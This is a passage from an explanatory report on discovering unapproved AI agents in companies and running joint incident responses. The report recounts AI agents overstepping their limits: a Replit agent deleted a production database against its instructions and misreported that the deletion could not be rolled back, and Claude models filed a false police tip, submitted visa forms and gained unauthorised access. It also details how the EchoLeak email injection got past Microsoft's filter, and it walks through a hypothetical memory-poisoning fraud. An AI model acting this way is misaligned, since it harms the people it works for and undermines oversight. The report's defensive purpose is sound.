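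A CISO searching alone will probably find connections but not know which ones the company has approved. The CAIO has that list of approvals but cannot check it alone. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that in IBM's 2026 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, only 19% said their governance and security teams coordinated on AI. Respondents could choose several answers from a list, so some whose teams did coordinate may not have selected this one.

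### Comparing the search with the inventory

The company then compares what it found with its declared inventory, the list of AI that people have reported to it. Vought requires US federal agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses every year, and the CAIO must maintain it. A company could do the same, but a yearly update is too slow for agents that an employee can install in an afternoon.

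The obvious concern is an agent that the search finds but the inventory lacks. Agents that the inventory lists but the search misses are also useful to know about. If the manufacturer's inventory lists 40 running agents and the search finds only 30 of them, the search has missed a quarter of the known agents and will probably do worse with agents that somebody has tried to hide. When an agent appears on both lists but with different tools, the difference reveals that an approved agent has gained new powers.

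The two lists have to use the same unit. The federal inventory is organized by use, and a single use, such as "invoice processing", might involve four agents. A company looking for unapproved agents needs a separate entry for each agent, with its login and tools.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

Comparing the results of two incomplete searches can show roughly how many agents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

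Suppose a device scan finds 60 agents, and a review of third-party access finds 50. Thirty agents appear in both results, so the company has found 80 different agents (60 + 50 − 30). The device scan found 30 of the 50 agents in the access review, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the agents in the company, its 60 agents imply a total of 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

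60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The company has found 80 of them, so about 20 are missing.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so an agent found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, both searches easily find well-known products, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If there were another 40 home-made scripts that neither search could detect, the true total would be 140, but the formula would still give 100.

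The estimate can also be too high. If the device scan finds mostly agents on laptops and the access review finds mostly agents in the cloud, the two results will hardly overlap. If they share only ten agents, the company has found 100 different agents, which might be all there are, but the formula gives 300. Poor record-keeping can also raise the estimate. If ten of the 30 shared agents are listed under different names and staff fail to match them, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

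Even if the searches are independent and the records match perfectly, chance means the total could be from roughly 85 to 115 agents, so about five to 35 could be missing.

A more convincing check would be to pick 40 employees at random and go through their work with them, looking for agents. If this turns up ten agents and eight were already on the company's list, the list covers about 80% of agents of that kind. Picking employees at random keeps the company from looking only where agents are easy to find. But ten agents is a small sample, and the check depends on employees being willing to help.

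### How common shadow AI is

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the most careful account of the shadow AI figures in IBM's latest breach report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored and analysed the study, and sells security products that the findings favour. The table compares the results with those in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

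| Finding | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations with an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| No finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |

Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 43% isn't the share of all organisations where shadow AI has caused an incident. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents, but ComplexDiscovery gives it as a share of the sample, as the 2025 report does with its 20%. Ponemon studies different organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random. The rise from 20% to 43% is still large enough to suggest a real increase, although some organisations may simply have started looking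 for shadow AI.

The cost figures are weaker evidence of a growing problem. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $760,000 more than in the previous report, but the average for all breaches also rose, by $550,000. The widely quoted figure of $670,000 in the 2025 report is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with high levels of shadow AI and those with little or none. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI probably have other weaknesses too, so removing it might save them much less than that.

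Most of these incidents may not have involved agents, since IBM's definition also covers an employee pasting data into a chatbot. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work. That figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders, who could at best estimate what their colleagues were doing. Microsoft commissioned the survey and sells software for managing agents.

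Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO, who had no product to sell, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water. All but one described shadow AI as widespread, and one participant thought 80% or 90% of people used it. But people were using chatbots and reading the answers themselves, and the researchers found no evidence of shadow agents.

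OpenClaw was spreading through other workplaces in the same months. On 29 January, *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Token Security had found employees using OpenClaw at 22% of its customers. Bitdefender (2026), another security company, saw staff install hundreds of agents on company machines, often with a single line of commands.

Token's 22% is a share of companies and could reflect very few people. If every customer had 1,000 employees who each decided independently, one user per 4,000 employees would put at least one user in 22% of the companies. Token's customers may also employ more programmers than a water utility does, and the Australian executives may not have known about agents on their own networks. All of these findings could be correct if chatbots are nearly everywhere and a small number of people run agents, which can do much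 more damage than chatbots can.

### Bans, amnesty and fast approval

Many companies responded to OpenClaw by banning it. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) lists Naver, Kakao and Danggeun among them. A Meta executive told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. In September, Lin wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), a post on the project's own blog, that most IT departments banned such agents by default. Lin gave no figures and was announcing a version meant to satisfy those departments.

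A temporary ban made sense in January. Balilti describes hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that were open to anyone on the internet and contained keys and conversation histories. No company could have reviewed the program properly in the week or two it took to become popular, and waiting a month would have been a minor inconvenience for most employees.

It is less clear that a lasting ban stops people from using AI. The only organisation in the Australian study that had seen no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking, but that is the account of one executive, who wouldn't see staff using their phones instead. Canale and Soulis cite a model of "bring your own AI" in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline policy, though that result depends on what the modellers assumed about employees. In the global study of 48,000 people, 44% admitted to using AI in ways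 that broke their employer's policies, so rules alone don't prevent it. But the study doesn't show whether stricter rules make people hide more. To find out, researchers would have to measure AI use before and after a ban, without relying on employees' honesty, and compare it with use at a similar company that had no ban.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that shadow AI persisted even after organisations introduced official tools. An employee may prefer the tool they already know, or the official one may not do the job.

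An amnesty gives people a reason to come forward. The manufacturer could allow 30 days in which anyone may declare an agent without punishment, provided they haven't used it to steal or to harm someone. The CISO would learn which systems the agents can reach, and the CAIO would learn what work people want agents to do. A manager could fairly object that this rewards employees who ignored the rules and will encourage others to build agents before seeking approval. Holding the amnesty only once, with a firm closing date, reduces that problem. After that, official approval has to be quick enough that avoiding it isn't worth the trouble.

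Reviewing agents quickly takes enough staff. If each review takes three hours, 80 agents take 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. The two offices should therefore start with agents that read outside text, have access to sensitive data or systems, and can act externally, which is the combination to avoid under Meta's rule. They can probably decide the same day on an agent that only rewrites public product descriptions.

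The manufacturer would probably do best to combine the two. It would ban unapproved agents from company accounts and data, which it can enforce by refusing access, and offer an amnesty and quick approval for the rest. A ban on agents that employees run at home would be much harder to enforce, and trying would mean watching employees closely.

### The privacy objection

Some discovery methods reveal far more about employees than about agents. *Fighting the Shadow AI Threat* (Coker, 2026), an article sponsored by the security company Akamai, reports Akamai's finding that nearly half of AI conversations in companies run through personal accounts. Employees use those accounts for private matters as well as work. A security team that recorded everything employees typed into chatbots might collect a question about a medical diagnosis or a draft complaint about the team's own manager.

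To find the buyer's agent, the CISO's staff need to know which program is running, which AI service it contacts and which company systems it can reach. Even if employees should expect monitoring on a company laptop, the company can exercise its right to protect its data without reading the buyer's conversations with the agent.

Agent Detector shows that a narrower search is possible. It reads settings and connections on the laptop but never the content, and it doesn't block anything. When it finds an agent, it notifies the employee and records their acknowledgment. The employee then knows about the search and can explain what the agent is for. The notice would also alert someone acting in bad faith, so the CISO may sometimes need to investigate secretly. A secret investigation should require a specific suspicion and the agreement of someone outside the security office, such as the company's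 lawyer.

If the company doesn't collect the content, it may learn that a clerk's laptop contacts a chatbot every day but not whether the clerk has pasted in the payroll. It can reduce the risk of a leak by limiting who can open the payroll files. For personal devices, it can review the access that its own systems have granted without inspecting the devices themselves.

Employees will also watch how the company treats the first person to declare an unapproved agent. If the company says it is only looking for agents but then uses the results to judge who works hardest, nobody is likely to declare anything during the next amnesty.

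### Approve, restrict, replace or remove

Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems, which found that once organisations knew about a system, they phased it out, replaced it, or kept it and had IT or a business department manage it. A company can also keep an agent but reduce what it is allowed to do. The CISO's staff should first suspend any access that looks dangerous. They and the CAIO's staff can then review the agent with its user and a manager willing to be its business owner. As with any other agent, the business owner decides, and either office can block.

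Suppose the search at the manufacturer finds a script that summarises public tender notices each morning. It has no access to company systems and saves a salesperson an hour a week. The company can approve it, add it to the inventory and name the sales manager as its business owner.

The buyer's agent is a harder case because it reads strangers' emails and can send replies. If it spots late deliveries well, the company could restrict it to reading the order system and drafting messages for the buyer to send. The buyer loses a little time, but an instruction hidden in an email can no longer make the agent send other suppliers' prices to an attacker. If the approved office assistant can already do this work, it may be better to replace the buyer's agent with it, so that the two offices have one fewer model and set of tools to test. They should let the buyer try the approved assistant first,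 because if it misses half the late deliveries, someone will soon start using another unapproved agent.

The company should remove an agent if nobody will take responsibility for it or if its risk clearly outweighs its usefulness. Before switching it off for good, the company should check what depends on it. For example, a warehouse may have relied for months on an agent that reorders packaging, even though the person who built it has left and nobody else knows how it works. Someone then has to take over the reordering on the day the agent stops.

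Besides deleting the program, the CISO's staff should keep a copy of its logs, cancel every key and access grant it used, and change any password it stored in plain text. They should also look for scheduled tasks and scripts it created, since one of these could start it again.

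## AI incidents and the joint response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or contributes to harm, with or without an attacker. Both approved and unapproved agents can cause one. The CISO's staff usually have a procedure for security incidents, but it normally starts with signs of an intruder or a broken security rule, and an agent can cost a company money without producing either.

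### Incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls actual harm from AI an "incident" and potential harm a "hazard". The full definition of an incident, reproduced on the research blog beSpacific, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It does not require an attacker. It also doesn't mention lost money, but the OECD leaves some flexibility over scope, and a company would be wise to include financial losses.

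NIST's incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61 revision 3 (2025), takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from US federal law. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent misreads a genuine invoice and pays $4,800 instead of $3,200. It uses its own login and a tool it is permitted to use, and the amount is under its limit. Overpaying a supplier breaks no security policy, so a security analyst who applied NIST's definition could correctly close the case. The manufacturer would still have overpaid by $1,600, and the agent might misread the next invoice too.

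A vulnerability report describes a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. In a near miss, something has already gone wrong, but a control or luck prevented the harm. For example, the agent might try to pay the same large invoice three times in a week and reach the supplier's weekly limit on the third attempt. The second payment would be an incident and the refused third payment a near miss. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to prioritise reviewing high-risk cases in which a guardrail triggered or a human refused an action. At the manufacturer, refused payments would appear in the payment system's log, which the CAIO's staff have no routine reason to read.

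Near misses cause no harm, so a company has to rank them by the harm they could have caused. The OECD calls the worst ones "serious AI hazards", which, according to the trade association techUK, are those that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

### EchoLeak: a flaw with no known victims

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and files. They named it EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

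The attacker only had to send an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The instructions then made Copilot put sensitive text from those documents into the web address of an image. The recipient's browser fetched the image without the recipient clicking on anything, which sent the text to the attacker.

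Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been victims. EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability and, in the OECD's terms, a hazard. A customer's CISO would have seen a new entry in a list of vulnerabilities, had no patch to install, and could reasonably have closed the entry within a minute.

The CAIO's staff might never have heard about it, because such lists go to security teams. But they may have built other assistants that read outside email, open internal files and display images from the web, and Microsoft's fix would not have protected those. The CISO's staff should therefore pass on reports about AI products even when there is nothing to patch, and the CAIO's staff should reply with a list of the company's agents that might have the same weakness.

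### Replit: a deleted database and no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's production database, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Nobody had attacked the agent. It had valid access, and the database carried out a valid command, so software that detects stolen passwords or malware would have found nothing unusual. The agent also produced a message that the deletion could not be rolled back, but Lemkin tried a rollback and recovered the data.

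Lemkin was the user, the business owner and the first responder. In a larger company, an employee would probably report a misbehaving agent to the CAIO's staff, while IT or the CISO's staff would hold the backups. If the CAIO's staff believed the agent's message, they might spend days re-entering data that a database administrator could restore in minutes. Whoever receives the first report should bring in the people who control the backups, even if the agent's output indicates that they won't work.

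Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Unlike Lemkin's ban on changes, that separation doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### A false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

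Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with cases in which Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server and had accessed data that required a fee. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

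The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and most accounts say that it told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, after it had completed its technical review. Detection therefore took almost 90% of the delay, and a faster review could have saved at most nine days.

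Those nine days still matter, because a false tip can mislead an investigation while someone studies the model. Anthropic could have sent the police a two-line warning on the first day and the technical explanation later. The spam filter caught the tip, so this may have been only a near miss, but Anthropic couldn't know that until the police looked. A company should warn the people who might be affected before it decides how to classify the event.

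The police found no sign of a break-in, so their security team had nothing to respond to. The people running the test were best placed to notice the tip, but they would have needed a way to spot a submitted form among many ordinary page visits.

### Three payments of $4,800

Suppose a fraudster sends the manufacturer a forged letter from its packaging supplier, and a clerk adds a second bank account to the supplier's record without calling the phone number on file. The testers found the same weakness in the company's red-team exercise, except that in this case a person made the change.

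On Thursday the fraudster emails the agent an invoice for $4,800 with a hidden instruction. The agent pays it and saves a note in its memory that this supplier now bills in instalments, all against the same purchase order. On Friday the fraudster sends a reminder with no hidden instruction, and the agent, with the note in its model's context, pays another $4,800. A third payment that week would exceed the $10,000 weekly limit, so the fraudster sends the next reminder on Monday, and the agent pays again, bringing the total to $14,400.

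The table shows a sensible response.

| When | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:10 | Report three payments against one order | Any employee; here, a clerk |
| 9:20 | Declare a joint incident | The duty analyst in either office |
| 9:25 | Block the agent's payment tool | The duty analyst |
| 9:30 | Ask the bank to recall the money; suspend the false account in the supplier's file | Head of accounts payable |
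| 9:45 | Copy the records, then stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Incident lead, from the CISO's staff |
| 11:00 | Search for other false payments and other affected agents | Incident lead |
| 14:00 | Decide whom to notify | General counsel |
| Wednesday | Establish the cause | CISO for the attack; CAIO for the agent's behaviour |
| Thursday | Clean the agent's memory | CAIO, after the incident lead confirms that the evidence is safe |
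| Friday | Let the agent sort invoices without paying them | Head of accounts payable, unless an office blocks |
| Following Wednesday | Let the agent make payments again | Head of accounts payable, unless an office blocks |

### Who declares an incident

A duty analyst might find that an AI agent has paid the same order three times. This could be fraud, a malfunction or a supplier that bills in instalments. If the chief AI officer and chief information security officer had to agree on the cause before responding, they would have to wait for the results of the next day's investigation.

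The trigger should therefore depend on the outcome, such as "an agent has paid, deleted, disclosed or published something that nobody with authority intended". Under NIST's guide, organisations declare an incident when an event meets criteria they have defined themselves, so the manufacturer only has to add this criterion to its list.

A low threshold will sometimes stop an agent that is working correctly. The manufacturer's agent saves about $1,000 of clerks' time per working day, so shutting it off for a day by mistake costs much less than one payment of $4,800. Stopping it for a day is cheaper if the chance of preventing such a payment is more than about one in five. The calculation would be different for an agent that schedules ambulances, because stopping it could delay emergency care.

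One person should then lead the response. That person would naturally come from the CISO's office, which usually has staff on call and experience of working under pressure, but the CAIO should name a deputy who can explain the agent. If the cause turns out to be a malfunction, the deputy can take over. The two should keep a single written log throughout, so that nobody has to reconstruct the first day from two sets of notes.

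### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

An agent's current working text may exist only in a running program, and stopping the program can erase it. The analyst can avoid this by first blocking the agent in the payment system, which stops the payments but leaves the program running. The incident lead then copies the records before shutting the agent down. If the agent were sending out customers' files, it would be better to shut it down immediately and accept the loss of some evidence.

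Software can take the first step faster than an analyst. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for its test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An automatic rule at the manufacturer could have held the second payment because the order was already fully paid.

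Revoking credentials means cancelling every key and token the agent holds, including any it has passed to other agents. This is harder when programs share accounts. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents. The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys, so the figure is rough.

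The investigators will need:

- the standing instructions and every prompt
- the emails, attachments and database results that the agent retrieved
- its memory, with the date and source of each note
- each tool call, with the values sent and the reply
- the exact model version and settings, and any filter's decisions

The AI Incident Response Framework (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives similar advice. It adapts NIST's approach for AI systems and treats prompt logs, tool use and changes to memory as evidence. Stojan also cites a survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection. Only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

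Companies also delete logs too soon. A 30-day limit would have erased the record of the false police tip six weeks before Anthropic found it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an older case, from January 2026, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real system during a hacking test. Staff missed it when they first searched about 141,000 transcripts, because the search left out a set that they found only in August. They later scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

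The manufacturer has far less data to store. If the full record of one email is 200 kilobytes, 10,000 emails a month come to about 2 gigabytes, so storing a year of records costs almost nothing. The records contain suppliers' prices and bank details, so few people should be able to open them, and the agent should not be able to change them.

### How quickly companies respond

The manufacturer blocks its agent 15 minutes after the clerk's call, but most companies probably take longer. In a survey by the security company Trellix, published in October 2026, 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees said it took about seven hours on average to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

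The 15-hour average comes from the CISOs' own estimates and covers all insider incidents, not just those involving AI. At the 587 companies that had insider incidents, AI or other autonomous systems caused an average of 28% of them, and people caused the rest. The 15-hour average also leaves out undiscovered incidents, which may well include the longest ones. The false police tip took more than 1,700 hours to detect.

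The survey also found that 95% of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. This counts any link, however minor, and Trellix sells products for dealing with such incidents. A more informative finding is that 79% of the CISOs said AI made these incidents slower and more complicated to investigate, which fits the number of records the manufacturer's staff have to collect.

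Even so, the manufacturer could lose money in eight hours. The agent had used only $4,800 of the new week's limit by Tuesday morning, so if the fraudster's next reminder arrived at 2 p.m. and the agent was still running, it could pay a fourth time.

### Finding the cause when a rerun may differ

On Wednesday the CAIO's staff rebuild the agent on a test system and give it Friday's email again. If the agent doesn't pay this time, they have learned very little, because it may misbehave in only some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of the same hacking challenge. At that rate, an investigator who repeated the challenge once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who repeated it ten times would still have about a 10% chance.

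The staff therefore run Friday's email 20 times with the agent's memory as it was that day and 20 times with the suspicious note removed. If the agent pays 14 times with the note and never without it, the note almost certainly contributed to the payment, because chance is very unlikely to produce such a difference. The staff can make this comparison only because someone saved the memory and the vendor still offers the same model version. If the vendor is about to retire that version, the CAIO should ask on the first day for continued access.

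Meanwhile, the CISO's staff trace the note to Thursday's email and the false account to the forged letter. They check whether the fraudster wrote to other departments. Searching for the exact wording would miss a rewritten version, so they also look for any memory note that came from an outside email.

Investigators should look beyond the hidden instruction, because the fraud also needed a clerk who skipped a phone call, an agent that could save notes from strangers' emails, and a payment system that would pay one order three times. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, in which investigators examine how people, software and controls together allowed an accident, instead of looking for one broken part. For a loss of $14,400, an afternoon's meeting with the clerk, the CAIO's engineer and someone from the payments team would probably be enough.

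### Cleaning the memory and recovering the money

Deleting the hostile email or changing the agent's password would not fix the agent, because the instruction is now in its memory. Stojan describes a similar finding by the security company Check Point that a planted configuration file that an agent trusts in every session can outlast the conversation that delivered it.

The simplest remedy is to restore the memory from a copy made before Thursday. NIST's guide advises organisations to check backups before restoring from them, and here that means looking for earlier notes from the same sender. The agent will lose any legitimate notes it has saved since Thursday, but there may be only a dozen, and a clerk can re-enter them. The staff also have to remove the email from anywhere the agent might read it again, including search indexes and the memories of other agents. Otherwise the agent could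 save the same note again.

A bank can often recall a payment only while the money is still in the receiving account, so the head of accounts payable phones the bank at 9:30, before anyone has established the cause. If the bank recovers Monday's payment but the fraudster has already withdrawn the other two, the manufacturer loses $9,600.

Other actions may be harder to reverse than a payment. A company can restore a database, as Lemkin did, if a good backup exists. It can withdraw a false police tip, but by then detectives may have spent days on it. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to build in ways to return an agent to a known good version, but this doesn't undo what the agent changed elsewhere.

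### Whom the company has to tell

Most of the new laws on AI incidents apply to companies that develop AI. A company that only uses agents is more likely to have duties under older laws on personal data and investors. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Any organisation responsible for leaked personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | May 2018 |
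| US SEC disclosure rule | Most listed companies, for material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after judging the incident material | December 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider; an organisation using it must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities | Usually 15 days for the provider; 10 for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 for most stand-alone systems |
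| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | The model's developer | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Under the agreement, the rules will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether a person should get credit, but not paying for supplies such as cardboard boxes. A company that builds its own agent to screen applicants and puts it into service under its own name has a provider's duties, even if it doesn't sell AI and another company developed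 the model.

Every US state requires notice to people whose sensitive personal data has leaked, and since January 2026 California has generally set a 30-day deadline. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, although the details depend on a rule from CISA.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the website failed to load. In response, a White House task force demanded that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional". Cross does not suggest that the demand covers companies that use agents but don't develop them.

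The manufacturer probably has no legal duty to report its $9,600 loss to a regulator, because its agent isn't high-risk, the loss is far too small to be material and no leak of personal data has been found. The general counsel should confirm this on Tuesday afternoon, because if the search does find a leak, the 72-hour reporting deadline may already be running. Involving a lawyer early also protects the CISO, since the Uber case was about concealment.

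The company should tell some people about the incident even if no law requires it. The packaging supplier should hear that a fraudster is using its name, the insurer may require prompt notice, and the police can't look for the fraudster without a report. The model's vendor may be able to warn other customers. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (2025) has checklists for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It focuses on cybersecurity, so it would help less if the agent had simply misread an invoice.

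### Authorising a restart

The head of accounts payable will want the agent back quickly. Six working days without it cost up to $6,000 in clerks' time, more than half of what the fraud cost. The CISO may want to wait for a promise that the fraud won't happen again, but the CAIO's staff can't make that promise.

A better condition for restarting the agent is that the same attack would fail to extract money even if it fooled the model again. The company changes the payment system to block payments beyond the value of a purchase order. It also requires a clerk's approval before the agent saves notes based on outside emails. The testers then attack the repaired agent with new emails, and the CAIO's staff run legitimate invoices through it, including some from suppliers that really do bill in instalments.

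These changes void the old approval record, so all three signatories have to sign a new one. They can restore the agent's work gradually, since ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in steps. From Friday, the manufacturer's agent can sort invoices while clerks make the payments. That recovers part of the savings and gives the staff several days of real mail to check for other strange notes.

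Sometimes nobody will find the cause, perhaps because the logs are incomplete or the agent behaves correctly in every rerun. The head of accounts payable can still accept the risk if the payment system limits the loss to an amount the department can afford, but the new record should list the cause as unknown and expire sooner, perhaps after one month instead of six. No such limit exists for an agent that can delete records or send out confidential files, so either office would have good reason to block its restart.
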